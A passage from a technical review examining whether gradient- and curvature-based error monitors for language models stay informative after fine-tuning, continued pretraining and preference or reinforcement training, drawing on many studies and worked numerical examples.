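EPGS could thus still rank answers correctly in a tuned domain if right and wrong answers had become equally confident, because 1 − *p* would be the same for both and the other two factors would decide the ranking. It would be less reliable if some errors became more confident than right answers. For an error at *p* = 0.999, 1 − *p* is a twentieth of its value for a right answer at *p* = 0.98, so the product of the other two factors would have to be more than 20 times larger for the error to score higher.

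### Flatness can be a sign of confidence

Saturation reduces curvature as well as gradients. With two options, the usual approximation to the Hessian is

*H* ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) *uu*ᵀ,

which has a top eigenvalue of *p*(1 − *p*)‖*u*‖². The approximation leaves out a term for how *u* itself changes with the weights, but that term contains the factor 1 − *p* too. Both disappear as *p* approaches 1.

The film-review classifier has no hidden layers, so the formula is exact for it. The squared length of its input is 14. Its top curvature is 3.5 before training (*p* = 0.5) and 3.1 after one step (*p* = 0.67). At *p* = 0.99 it would be 0.14, even though the review would contain the same evidence.

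Networks with more classes behave the same way. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives an exact formula for the trace of the Hessian in an image network's convolutional layer. The formula contains the sum of *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) over the classes. With ten classes, the sum is 0.9 when all are equally likely, and it approaches 0 as the network becomes certain of one.

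Granziol used L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights, to test the link between flatness and good predictions. The penalty keeps the logits small and usually improves accuracy on new data. If flatness mostly reflects confidence, the penalty should therefore make networks both sharper and more accurate. In a simple classifier of handwritten digits, a stronger penalty raised validation accuracy from 93.5% to 94.1% and sharpness, measured by the top eigenvalue, from 12.3 to 15.8. In a larger image network, an improved training method gave better accuracy with 30 times the sharpness.

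#### The correlation of 0.855

In one direct check of their hypothesis, Liew and colleagues computed the top eigenvalue for 50 right and 50 wrong answers by Llama-3 to TriviaQA questions. All the answers were consistent and had a probability above 0.8. The eigenvalue was on average 2.5 times as large for the wrong answers as for the right ones, and its correlation with the EPGS score was 0.855.

Confidence alone could produce both results. If the right answers had a typical probability of 0.96 and the wrong ones 0.89, *p*(1 − *p*) would be 0.038 and 0.098, a ratio of about 2.5. The clean norm, (1 − *p*)‖*u*‖, shares its factors with the top eigenvalue, *p*(1 − *p*)‖*u*‖², so the two would correlate even if the noise added no information.

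The cosine may not measure this curvature. With two options, the approximate Hessian turns any shift in the weights into a change along *u*, which is parallel to the clean gradient, so the gradient gets longer or shorter without rotating. Liew and colleagues don't report a comparison of right and wrong answers with the same probability, which would show whether sharpness adds anything beyond probability.

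Their test of different layers suggests that confidence isn't the whole explanation. When they took the gradients from the output layer instead of the last block, Llama-2's AUROC fell from 0.692 to 0.510 on SQuAD and from 0.695 to 0.493 on Natural Questions. Llama-3's fell from 0.774 to 0.547 and from 0.771 to 0.596 on the same datasets, though it still reached 0.745 on TriviaQA. Both gradients depend equally on confidence, so a score that measured only confidence should have worked about as well with either.

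Liew and colleagues suggest that saturation masks the output layer's gradients. But the factor 1 − *p* multiplies the gradients of both layers, so saturation alone can't explain the gap. More likely, *u* contains information in the last block that it lacks in the output layer. That information could survive fine-tuning, though it isn't necessarily curvature.

Fine-tuning that raises confidence across a domain would flatten the loss around both right and wrong answers. An operator who saw low curvature on a drug-dose answer could then conclude only that the model was confident, which its output probability already showed. Curvature would add information only when compared across answers of similar probability.

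### Which errors are memorised

The hypothesis also assumes that confident errors are memorised and facts are not. Some of the evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) measured the curvature of the loss with respect to each training image and averaged it over training. When they corrupted some training examples, they could identify them with a high AUROC by ranking all the examples by curvature.

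But the sharpest examples in their datasets were a mixture of mislabelled images, conflicting images and correct but unusual ones. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) helps explain why. It compares this curvature with a memorisation score, which measures how much an image's presence in the training set helps a network classify it correctly. The paper derives an upper limit on curvature that rises with the memorisation score, and tests the link in experiments with hundreds of networks on two image datasets. Mislabelled images and rare but correctly labelled ones both have high memorisation scores because the rest of the training set doesn't help the network predict their labels.

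Even as a measure of memorisation, curvature may work better for a whole model than for one example. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that once image-generating models begin to memorise, curvature on training images separates from curvature on validation images. But curvature at a single image did not indicate how many copies of that image the model produced.

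#### Removing the weights behind memorised text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied memorisation in language models by editing their weights. They started from the finding that a single memorised example is sharp, but each in its own direction. If 100 memorised passages each have a curvature of 10 in a direction where the others have none, the average curvature in each of those directions is only 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage still averages 1. Memorised material therefore looks flat in an average over much data, while shared skills look sharp.

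They estimated this average curvature over about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest components from three layers of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the share of the original performance that remained.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
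| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

True facts and arithmetic thus depend partly on the same narrowly used weights as memorised text. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, dropping by 78% for the chief executives of companies but hardly changing for the largest cities of countries. Merullo and colleagues caution that these weights could perform precise calculations for a task instead of storing memorised answers.

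Liew and colleagues accept that EPGS may flag rare facts and consider this desirable where mistakes are costly. It could be a bigger problem in a tuned domain, because rare facts may be what the operator tuned the model to learn. If a hospital's notes mention the dose of an unusual drug only twice, the model may have to memorise it, and a correct answer could look as sharp as a wrong one. Obscure facts don't always score high, though. One of the lowest scores among Liew and colleagues' published examples, 3.8, was for the fairly obscure fact that the Scottish Parliament has 73 constituency members.

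#### Errors that contradict what the model knows

The best support for the flat-fact, sharp-error hypothesis is another experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images. The classifier predicted the memorised wrong label for 81.6% of these images. After the researchers removed the flattest components, it did so for only 3.5%, and its accuracy on the true labels rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. The network could already recognise most of the images, but a small set of narrowly used weights had overridden the right answer.

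A typing error in a clinical note might work like this if it contradicts what the model has learned elsewhere. But some confident errors come from applying a general pattern too widely. For example, a model might recommend the usual dose for a new drug's class when the new drug needs half that. That answer would depend on features shared by many examples, so the loss around it should be flat, and a sharpness monitor would miss it.

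TruthfulQA partly tests the hypothesis, because its misconceptions appear in many texts and so should lie in flat minima for the same reason facts do. EPGS still reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70 on it. Either common misconceptions are sharper than the hypothesis implies, or EPGS detects something other than memorisation.

### Rescaling the weights

An older objection is that sharpness depends on how a network's weights represent a function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the weights of many networks can be changed to make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the outputs. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one weight and then another, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input. At a minimum, the curvature along each weight is proportional to the square of the other weight. Moving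 from the first pair to the second therefore divides the curvature along the first weight by 100, multiplies the curvature along the second by 100, and makes their sum about 50 times larger.

Granziol points out that the same rescaling changes gradients too.

Liew and colleagues reply that they compare answers within one fixed model, where nobody rescales anything. This reply is reasonable for ranking answers, although the ranking still depends on the scales that training happened to produce. If two answers rely on different parts of the network, rescaling one part would change the curvature for only one answer. The reply doesn't cover comparisons between the model before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

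Researchers have also looked for sharpness measures that rescaling can't change. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tests several of them on networks including fine-tuned versions of CLIP (a model of images and text) and BERT (a language model). In several cases the sharper networks did better on data unlike their training data, so fixing the rescaling problem did not restore the expected link between flatness and better generalization.

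Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, defend flatness with a different measure, the soft rank. It is the sum of *e*/(*e* + λ) over the eigenvalues *e* of the Hessian, where λ is the weight decay strength. With λ = 0.01, eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.0001 give 1.00 + 0.99 + 0.01 = 2.00. The soft rank roughly counts the directions with substantial curvature, so raising the first eigenvalue to 10,000 barely changes it.

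Under some further assumptions, they prove that for a calibrated model, the soft rank gives the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data. They still find it reliable for models that are not overly confident. It fails when a model makes very confident mistakes, which are the ones curvature monitors are meant to catch.

### Sharper base models after long pretraining

Longer pretraining can make a base model more sensitive to changes in its weights. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was the better base model, but after instruction tuning it did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. They did not see this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on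 up to 3 trillion tokens.

Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights of smaller models damaged their predictions on ordinary web text, and the damage was greater the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes much of this sensitivity to the learning rate. In simple forms of training, the top eigenvalue tends to rise until it reaches 2 divided by the learning rate, because steps in a sharper region would overshoot. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore raises this limit tenfold. In two language models whose developers kept the rate constant and then lowered it, sharpness stayed level during the constant phase and rose steeply afterwards.

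The number of training tokens may still matter. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive.

These increases are consistent with confidence tending to flatten the loss. Both groups measured average sensitivity on broad text, where many next-token predictions stay uncertain however long training lasts. On a narrow domain that the model has seen many times, saturation could dominate instead.

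A base model's sharpness also affects how much fine-tuning disturbs it. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that the increase in pretraining loss scales with the curvature in the direction fine-tuning moves the weights, times the squared distance they move. Rofin and colleagues found that sharper base models change their internal representations more during fine-tuning. A lower fine-tuning learning rate reduced these changes even when the models reached the same training loss.

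Both results suggest that raw curvature readings reflect the training schedule as well as what the model has learned, though neither measures whether right answers are flatter than wrong ones. If a hospital replaced its base model with a later checkpoint from the same pretraining run, taken after the learning rate had fallen, its sharpness readings could all rise even if the model's error rate stayed the same.

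## Evidence from supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining

No published study appears to have tested the argument directly by comparing a gradient monitor's AUROC on the same domain questions before and after fine-tuning. The researchers who built gradient monitors for language models tested them on models as released, and Kamat and colleagues consider it an advantage that Grad Detect doesn't require fine-tuning the monitored model.

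Four studies come closest to testing whether gradient-based reliability signals survive fine-tuning on the same domain. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several reliability scores work before and after fine-tuning. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used gradient norms to decide when to retrain a search model. Zhang and colleagues tracked the size of weight updates as a model learned new books. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) counted the errors that fine-tuning causes. The table ranks the studies by how much they reveal about a gradient monitor in a domain the model was tuned on.

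| Study | Covers a model before and after tuning | Uses gradients | Looks for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ko and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, for unfamiliar documents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Indirectly, through weight updates | No |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, but without a reliability score |

### Seven detectors before and after tuning

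Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models (LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B) separately on each of three question sets. In TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, the model answers from memory, while in SQuAD it gets the passage that contains the answer. They used LoRA and two variants, DoRA, which adapts the size and direction of the weights separately, and PiSSA, which starts LoRA's small matrices from the main directions of the existing weights. They also ran full fine-tuning once for each of the nine pairs of model and question set.

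All seven detectors use only the model's output. Three compare ten sampled answers: semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT (how many samples support the main answer) and degree of uncertainty (how closely the samples connect). Two measure confidence, one by the probability of the whole answer and the other by perplexity, which corrects that probability for length. The last two are mean token entropy, which averages how widely the model spreads its probability at each token, and predictive entropy, which averages the negative log-probability of the answers.

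The table gives the change in AUROC averaged over the nine pairs, with the lowest and highest change in brackets.

| Detector | LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA (averaged) | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | +0.060 (0.009 to 0.104) | +0.076 (0.054 to 0.142) |
| SelfCheckGPT | +0.064 (0.019 to 0.142) | +0.071 (0.025 to 0.164) |
| Degree of uncertainty | +0.039 (0.000 to 0.117) | +0.050 (0.008 to 0.146) |
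| Answer probability | +0.070 (0.013 to 0.112) | +0.084 (0.045 to 0.128) |
| Perplexity | +0.054 (0.009 to 0.100) | +0.064 (0.004 to 0.111) |
| Mean token entropy | +0.022 (−0.039 to 0.087) | +0.036 (−0.035 to 0.106) |
| Predictive entropy | +0.015 (−0.050 to 0.054) | +0.038 (−0.011 to 0.087) |

Accuracy changed much less. With the low-rank methods it rose by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points.

The average does not show some reversals. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.815 to between 0.853 and 0.869, depending on the low-rank method, and the score for answer probability rose from 0.815 to between 0.866 and 0.888. The score for mean token entropy fell from 0.846 to between 0.820 and 0.830. An operator who chose mean token entropy because it beat answer probability on the original model would therefore have the weaker of the two after fine-tuning.

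#### What this implies for a gradient monitor

Hu and colleagues did not test a gradient monitor, so any conclusion about one has to be derived algebraically. Answer probability improved in all nine pairs with both kinds of tuning. A last-layer gradient monitor that uses the model's own answers as labels ranks one-token answers in nearly the same order as answer probability does, so it would probably have improved too.

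With longer answers, the result depends on how the monitor combines the tokens. Averaging the loss over tokens makes the monitor more like perplexity, which improved less. SemGrad weights each token by its entropy, which makes it partly resemble mean token entropy, a detector that got worse for LLaMA and Qwen on both datasets they answered from memory. The study does not establish what happens in deeper layers to the margin gradient, the factor that might reveal a confident error.

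It is unclear whether tuning would have shrunk the gradients. In Hu and colleagues' plots, many of the uncertainty scores are bunched near zero before tuning and more spread out afterward. If the model became less confident on domain questions, the gradients on its own answers would have grown. The scores may have started low because the models had already been through instruction tuning, which often includes preference training that makes models overconfident.

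Hu and colleagues also recomputed the threshold, the median probability, for each model rather than keeping it fixed. Before tuning, LLaMA gave 34.7% of its wrong NQ-Open answers an above-median probability, and tuning lowered that share by up to 5 points. An operator who kept the old threshold could see a different result.

The training was also light. For TriviaQA and NQ-Open, it was a single pass over 2,500 questions in batches of 64, or about 40 weight updates, and the loss on held-out questions stayed close to the training loss. These models were far from the almost perfect fit to training examples that Premise 2 describes. The results are good evidence that confidence stays informative after light tuning, but weak evidence about whether it does once a model has been tuned until it has memorised its domain.

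### Answer length and the few-shot control

Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to more uniform answers. A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.8 but puts five other words before it, each with a probability of 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of 0.47, so a wrong one-word answer with a probability of 0.6 looks more reliable. If tuning teaches the model to give only the name, the right answer's probability rises to 0.8 and it ranks above the wrong one.

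The original LLaMA received a few-shot prompt with examples of short answers, to separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the change in weights. The prompt had ten examples for TriviaQA and NQ-Open and five for SQuAD.

| Question set and version | Mean length (tokens) | Standard deviation of length | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, original | 11.9 | 5.0 | 0.701 | 0.698 |
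| NQ-Open, few-shot | 10.9 | 9.0 | 0.675 | 0.626 |
| NQ-Open, LoRA | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.741 | 0.762 |
| TriviaQA, original | 7.1 | 4.3 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| TriviaQA, few-shot | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.807 | 0.800 |
| TriviaQA, LoRA | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.853 | 0.866 |
| SQuAD, original | 9.3 | 4.7 | 0.715 | 0.697 |
| SQuAD, few-shot | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| SQuAD, LoRA | 6.0 | 2.9 | 0.805 | 0.735 |

Both detectors improved whenever answer lengths became less varied and got worse otherwise. On TriviaQA, the prompt shortened answers on average but didn't make their lengths more uniform, and the scores fell.

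This is suggestive, but the control is weak. On NQ-Open, the prompt barely shortened the answers and nearly doubled their spread, so it didn't produce the format whose effect it was meant to isolate. On SQuAD, the prompt did produce that format, and prompting alone beat every tuned version of LLaMA on both confidence scores and both entropy scores. That fits the idea that format explains much of the gain, but it also means that changing the weights isn't always necessary. The spread in the table also covers a whole test set, whereas semantic entropy depends on how ten answers to the same question differ.

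More uniform answers do not necessarily make errors easier to detect. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) found that semantic entropy misses many errors because the model repeats nearly the same wrong answer. Detection relies on wrong answers varying in content, although variation in wording obscures that signal.

A gradient monitor should also benefit from more uniform answer lengths. Before tuning, the middle half of LLaMA's NQ-Open answers ran from 7 to 16 tokens. Under the square-root rule for averaged token gradients, that difference in length alone would make the gradient norms differ by a factor of 1.5. After LoRA, the range was 4 to 6 tokens and the factor would be 1.2. A monitor could therefore improve after tuning only because length adds less noise to its scores.

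### Hidden-state probes

Hu and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is right. They trained new probes for each tuned model and picked the best layer. The table shows the AUROC before tuning and the range across LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA after tuning.

| Model | NQ-Open | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.753 → 0.706–0.744 | 0.809 → 0.850–0.864 | 0.710 → 0.717–0.779 |
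| Mistral-7B | 0.775 → 0.723–0.728 | 0.867 → 0.867–0.868 | 0.781 → 0.745–0.760 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.760 → 0.727–0.752 | 0.856 → 0.865–0.868 | 0.736 → 0.737–0.746 |

On NQ-Open, every probe became worse at predicting whether an answer was correct, while answer probability became better at it. The improvement in answer probability therefore did not come from a clearer linear signal of correctness inside the model, though a non-linear classifier might still find a clearer signal there.

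These results matter most for Grad Detect, whose signal seems to come mainly from the model's representation of the question. Even with new reference gradients and a retrained classifier, it could lose some accuracy after fine-tuning on a dataset like NQ-Open, for a reason unrelated to shrinking gradients.

### Training that teaches new facts

Fine-tuning for a hospital or law firm often aims to add knowledge, which can cause new errors. Gekhman and others reported this in 2024, and Kaplan and colleagues reproduced it with simple questions about people, places and works. Kaplan's group trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't, then tested it on other facts it could recall before training.

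Accuracy on those held-out facts peaked at 93% during the first one or two passes, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites similar findings for long answers and for instruction data.

When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned just 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% of the held-out ones. Hu and colleagues' main low-rank runs also changed only attention layers and stopped after one pass. These runs probably taught the model few new facts, which may be one reason the detectors did so well.

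The new errors tend to involve things similar to those in the new facts. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning even a million facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting. By the same logic, a model that learns about new drugs would be most likely to forget facts about drugs with similar names.

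Kaplan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether the model was confident in these errors. Two papers give some reason to think it was. *PRISM* (2026) argues that training on a single correct answer pushes a model to reproduce confidently what it doesn't reliably know. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models that had learned invented biographies also gave confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training data. If errors about held-out facts are equally confident, their own-answer gradients will be small. Sharpness might not reveal these errors either, because the model never saw the wrong answer about Milan in training and so can't have memorised it.

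#### Repeated passes

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) varied the number of passes, also with Qwen2.5-1.5B. After three passes, the model answered over 95% of the known training questions correctly and about half of the unknown ones. After 20 passes, it got over 95% of the unknown ones right too. The pattern of hallucinations was similar after 1, 5 and 20 passes.

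This is hard to reconcile with the early peak that Kaplan and colleagues found, unless the direction of the effect stayed the same while its size grew. Either way, gradients on the newly learned facts should shrink a great deal between the third pass and the twentieth, while the model keeps making errors elsewhere. That combination would hurt a monitor most. No one has measured the gradients on those errors.

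Zhang and colleagues made the closest measurement of this shrinkage when they tuned LLaMA-7B with LoRA for seven passes on books it hadn't seen. The average weight update fell steadily, mostly in the first two passes, which they interpret as a sign that the gradient norm is vanishing. But each update combines many examples, so the result bears on premise 1 rather than premise 2, and the size of an update also depends on the learning rate. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) also starts from the expectation that gradients on training data become "stable and flat", and uses it to detect which data a model has seen.

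How a gradient's strength is spread over different directions can carry information that its length doesn't. *GradSentry* (2026) uses this spread to look for poisoned training examples, which an attacker plants to make a model misbehave. It scores each example by how evenly the strength of its output-layer gradient is spread. It found every poisoned example in its tests with full fine-tuning, and the scores of clean and poisoned examples also differed with LoRA. A poisoned example is a much cruder anomaly than an error such as a wrong drug dose, so this is weak evidence about detecting such errors.

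### Continued pretraining

There is less evidence on continued pretraining, and none of it involves a gradient monitor. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) examined checkpoints from the general pretraining of three models, Olmo 3 7B, Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B. Its main score, self-consistency, is the total probability of all wordings of the model's top answer. On TriviaQA, the score's AUROC at later checkpoints was 0.88 to 0.90, so confidence was still useful after long training on plain text.

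Confidence scores from an earlier checkpoint, applied unchanged to later ones, still achieved an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, because questions that are hard for one checkpoint tend to be hard for the next.

Wang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another got wrong. On these questions, the copied scores do no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. Fresh self-consistency scores were higher for the checkpoint with the right answer in roughly 63% to 68% of cases, with equal weight given to questions the later checkpoint newly got right and those it newly got wrong. Similarly, a gradient monitor's AUROC over all questions might hold steady after tuning even if the monitor failed on the answers that tuning had changed.

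Adapters can also be trained to make a model state its confidence. One trained when Olmo 3 7B was 10% of the way through pretraining reached an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model, against 0.885 for one trained on the finished model itself. In the other direction, the finished model's adapter scored only 0.671 on the early checkpoint. So a trained detector can still work after a large change in the weights. It is less clear whether Grad Detect would, because it relies on gradient directions staying the same.

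Thresholds may transfer less well than rankings. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2025) studied models tuned on one question-answering domain after another. Despite the title, this is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to continued pretraining on plain text. The study used conformal prediction, which uses labelled questions to set a threshold so that the returned set of answers contains the right one with a chosen probability. Different parts of TriviaQA needed different thresholds for Llama-3.1-8B. A single threshold can therefore miss the chosen probability when the mix of questions changes, even if the model stays the same.

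*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured epistemic uncertainty by how much separately trained copies of a model disagree. In small character-level models, disagreement changed little once training had passed about 25 bytes of text per parameter. That counts against the idea that epistemic uncertainty falls steadily with more training text, though these models were trained on general text and a narrow domain could behave differently.

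Copies that shared more of their training before splitting disagreed less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that methods that estimate uncertainty around a single trained solution miss part of it. The squared gradient norm is one such method, so it may understate uncertainty even before fine-tuning.

### Inputs from outside the domain

If gradients shrink on the domain, inputs from outside it that still have normal gradients would be easier to spot than before. Wrong answers inside the domain would be harder to spot, because their gradients would fall below the old threshold.

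Language models are often good at detecting out-of-domain inputs without fine-tuning. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, a 2023 paper cited in *Trust The Typical* (2026), calls pretrained models "near perfect" at this in its full title. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes later work in which fine-tuning on the domain improved detection further. One method in the survey compares a text's probability under the tuned model with its probability under the original. This works only because fine-tuning changes the model. After tuning on clinical notes, a clinical note should become much more probable, and a recipe shouldn't.

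Results for image models are less favourable. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that simply fine-tuning large vision models on a domain made them worse at detecting images from outside it, and attributed this to a loss of general features. The effect of fine-tuning on this task therefore seems to depend on the model and the method.

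Gradients can still separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs in adapted models. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) trained image classifiers only on domain data and found that gradient directions were consistent around familiar images but disorganised around unfamiliar ones. *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025) adapted a model through learned prompts and found that gradients on those prompts were larger for images of unknown classes than for images of known classes.

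Ko and colleagues came closest to using a gradient monitor on a model that keeps changing. Their retrievers turn documents and queries into vectors and return the documents closest to a query. The monitor treats a new document as a query and the retriever's own closest matches as the right results, much like an own-answer label. It then computes the gradient norm of the training loss and compares it with the average for 3,000 familiar documents. If more than half of the documents in a new collection score above that average, the retriever trains on the collection.

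The flagged documents were harder to find. The BGE retriever found them for relevant queries 65% of the time, compared with 73% for all documents. Ko and colleagues then fed ten collections to another retriever, Contriever, one after the other. Using the monitor to decide when to train, they trained on only six of them. From the sixth collection onwards, this selective training gave better average results than training on every collection.

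The gradient norm thus remained useful after several rounds of training, at least for recognising unfamiliar text. But the monitor scored each collection before the retriever had trained on it. A hospital that has tuned its model on its own notes needs to know how the monitor performs on those notes after tuning. Mixing questions about cookery or football into the test could produce a high AUROC even if the monitor missed every wrong dose.

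## Evidence from preference training and reinforcement learning

Preference training and reinforcement learning raise the probability of answers that score well. Their objectives don't minimise the prediction loss or tie that probability to how often such answers are right. Premise 1, that training brings the average loss gradient close to zero, therefore doesn't apply to these methods. They can still shrink a monitor's readings by making the model more confident.

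### Why low prediction loss goes with calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. A miscalibrated model could lower its prediction loss with a simple adjustment, and long training on that loss should find the adjustment. For example, suppose a model gives its answers a probability of 70% on a large set of yes-or-no questions but gets only 60% of them right. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673.

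The underlying theory comes from Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), who prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of its outputs, such as replacing every 0.7 with 0.6, lowers its expected loss. The expected loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true frequency. If 70% of the cases given 0.7 are positive, any other number raises the loss, and if the frequency isn't 70%, switching to the true one lowers it. They also prove an approximate version for smooth adjustments, which a network could make with a few extra layers. The less these adjustments can lower the loss, the smaller the calibration error must be.

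This condition differs from a zero gradient because it concerns changes to the outputs rather than the weights, and loss on new data rather than training data. A network that has memorised its training labels has almost no training loss, but a simple adjustment to its outputs might still lower its loss on new examples. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Many passes over a small domain dataset could have the same effect on a language model, so even supervised fine-tuning preserves calibration only while the losses on seen and unseen examples stay close.

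Nakkiran and colleagues extend the theory to free-form answers. They sample several answers to a question, group them by meaning and use the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind would reduce its loss. The rest of their explanation is conjecture, supported by proofs of weaker statements. They assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn, and that an adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict how likely each meaning is before it starts writing.

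The experiments covered four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated in any answer style.

However, a calibrated model may still fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Losing calibration makes fixed confidence thresholds unreliable, but it harms the ranking only if wrong answers gain more confidence than right ones.

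### How a reward raises confidence

In RLHF, a number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has a simple form:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose the base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the odds are 2.33 to 1. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds by *e*², or 7.39, to 17.2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.945. The own-answer gradient factor, 1 − *p*, falls from 0.30 to 0.055, less than a fifth of its original size, although the model has learned nothing about which answers are right. The model still gives the first answer, so if that answer was right 70% of the time before training, it still is.

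With the true labels, the gradients grow instead. The average gradient was zero at 0.7, as with the biased coin, and is 0.245 after reward training. The mean squared gradient has risen from 0.21 to 0.27. Reward training has moved the model away from the minimum of the prediction loss while making the monitor's readings smaller.

Whether the ranking survives depends on how the reward varies between questions:

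| Answer | Base probability | Reward gap | New probability | Own-answer factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.70 | 1 | 0.945 | 0.055 |
| Wrong | 0.55 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Wrong, but in a style that raters like | 0.55 | 2 | 0.985 | 0.015 |

When the gaps are equal, the wrong answer still has the larger gradient. But if raters favour an assured tone and the wrong answer sounds more assured, the right answer has the larger gradient.

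Rewarding only correct answers doesn't prevent the inflation. For example, a model might face a set of questions it can't tell apart, where its first choice is right 70% of the time and its second choice 30%. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the first choice gets 0.4 more on average. The optimal probability for the first choice is then 0.84 when β is 0.5, and practically 1 when β is 0.001.

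DPO has the same optimum, with rewards inferred from people's choices. If people prefer one answer to another 70% of the time, the implied reward gap is 0.85. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training would, at the optimum, give the preferred one rather than the other 99.98% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum but moves the model toward it.

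### The reward gradient is a different gradient

Gradients can also vanish in reinforcement learning. With two possible answers, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the first answer's logit is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between their rewards, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the first answer. This gradient is zero if the model always gives the same answer or if both answers earn the same reward.

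Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, samples several answers to each question and weights each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If it samples eight answers and all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. But the model may have given eight different answers, each with a probability of 0.1. The own-answer gradient factor would then be 0.9 for each, and a monitor using it would correctly give a warning. Small gradients in a reinforcement learning log therefore don't show that a monitor has lost its signal.

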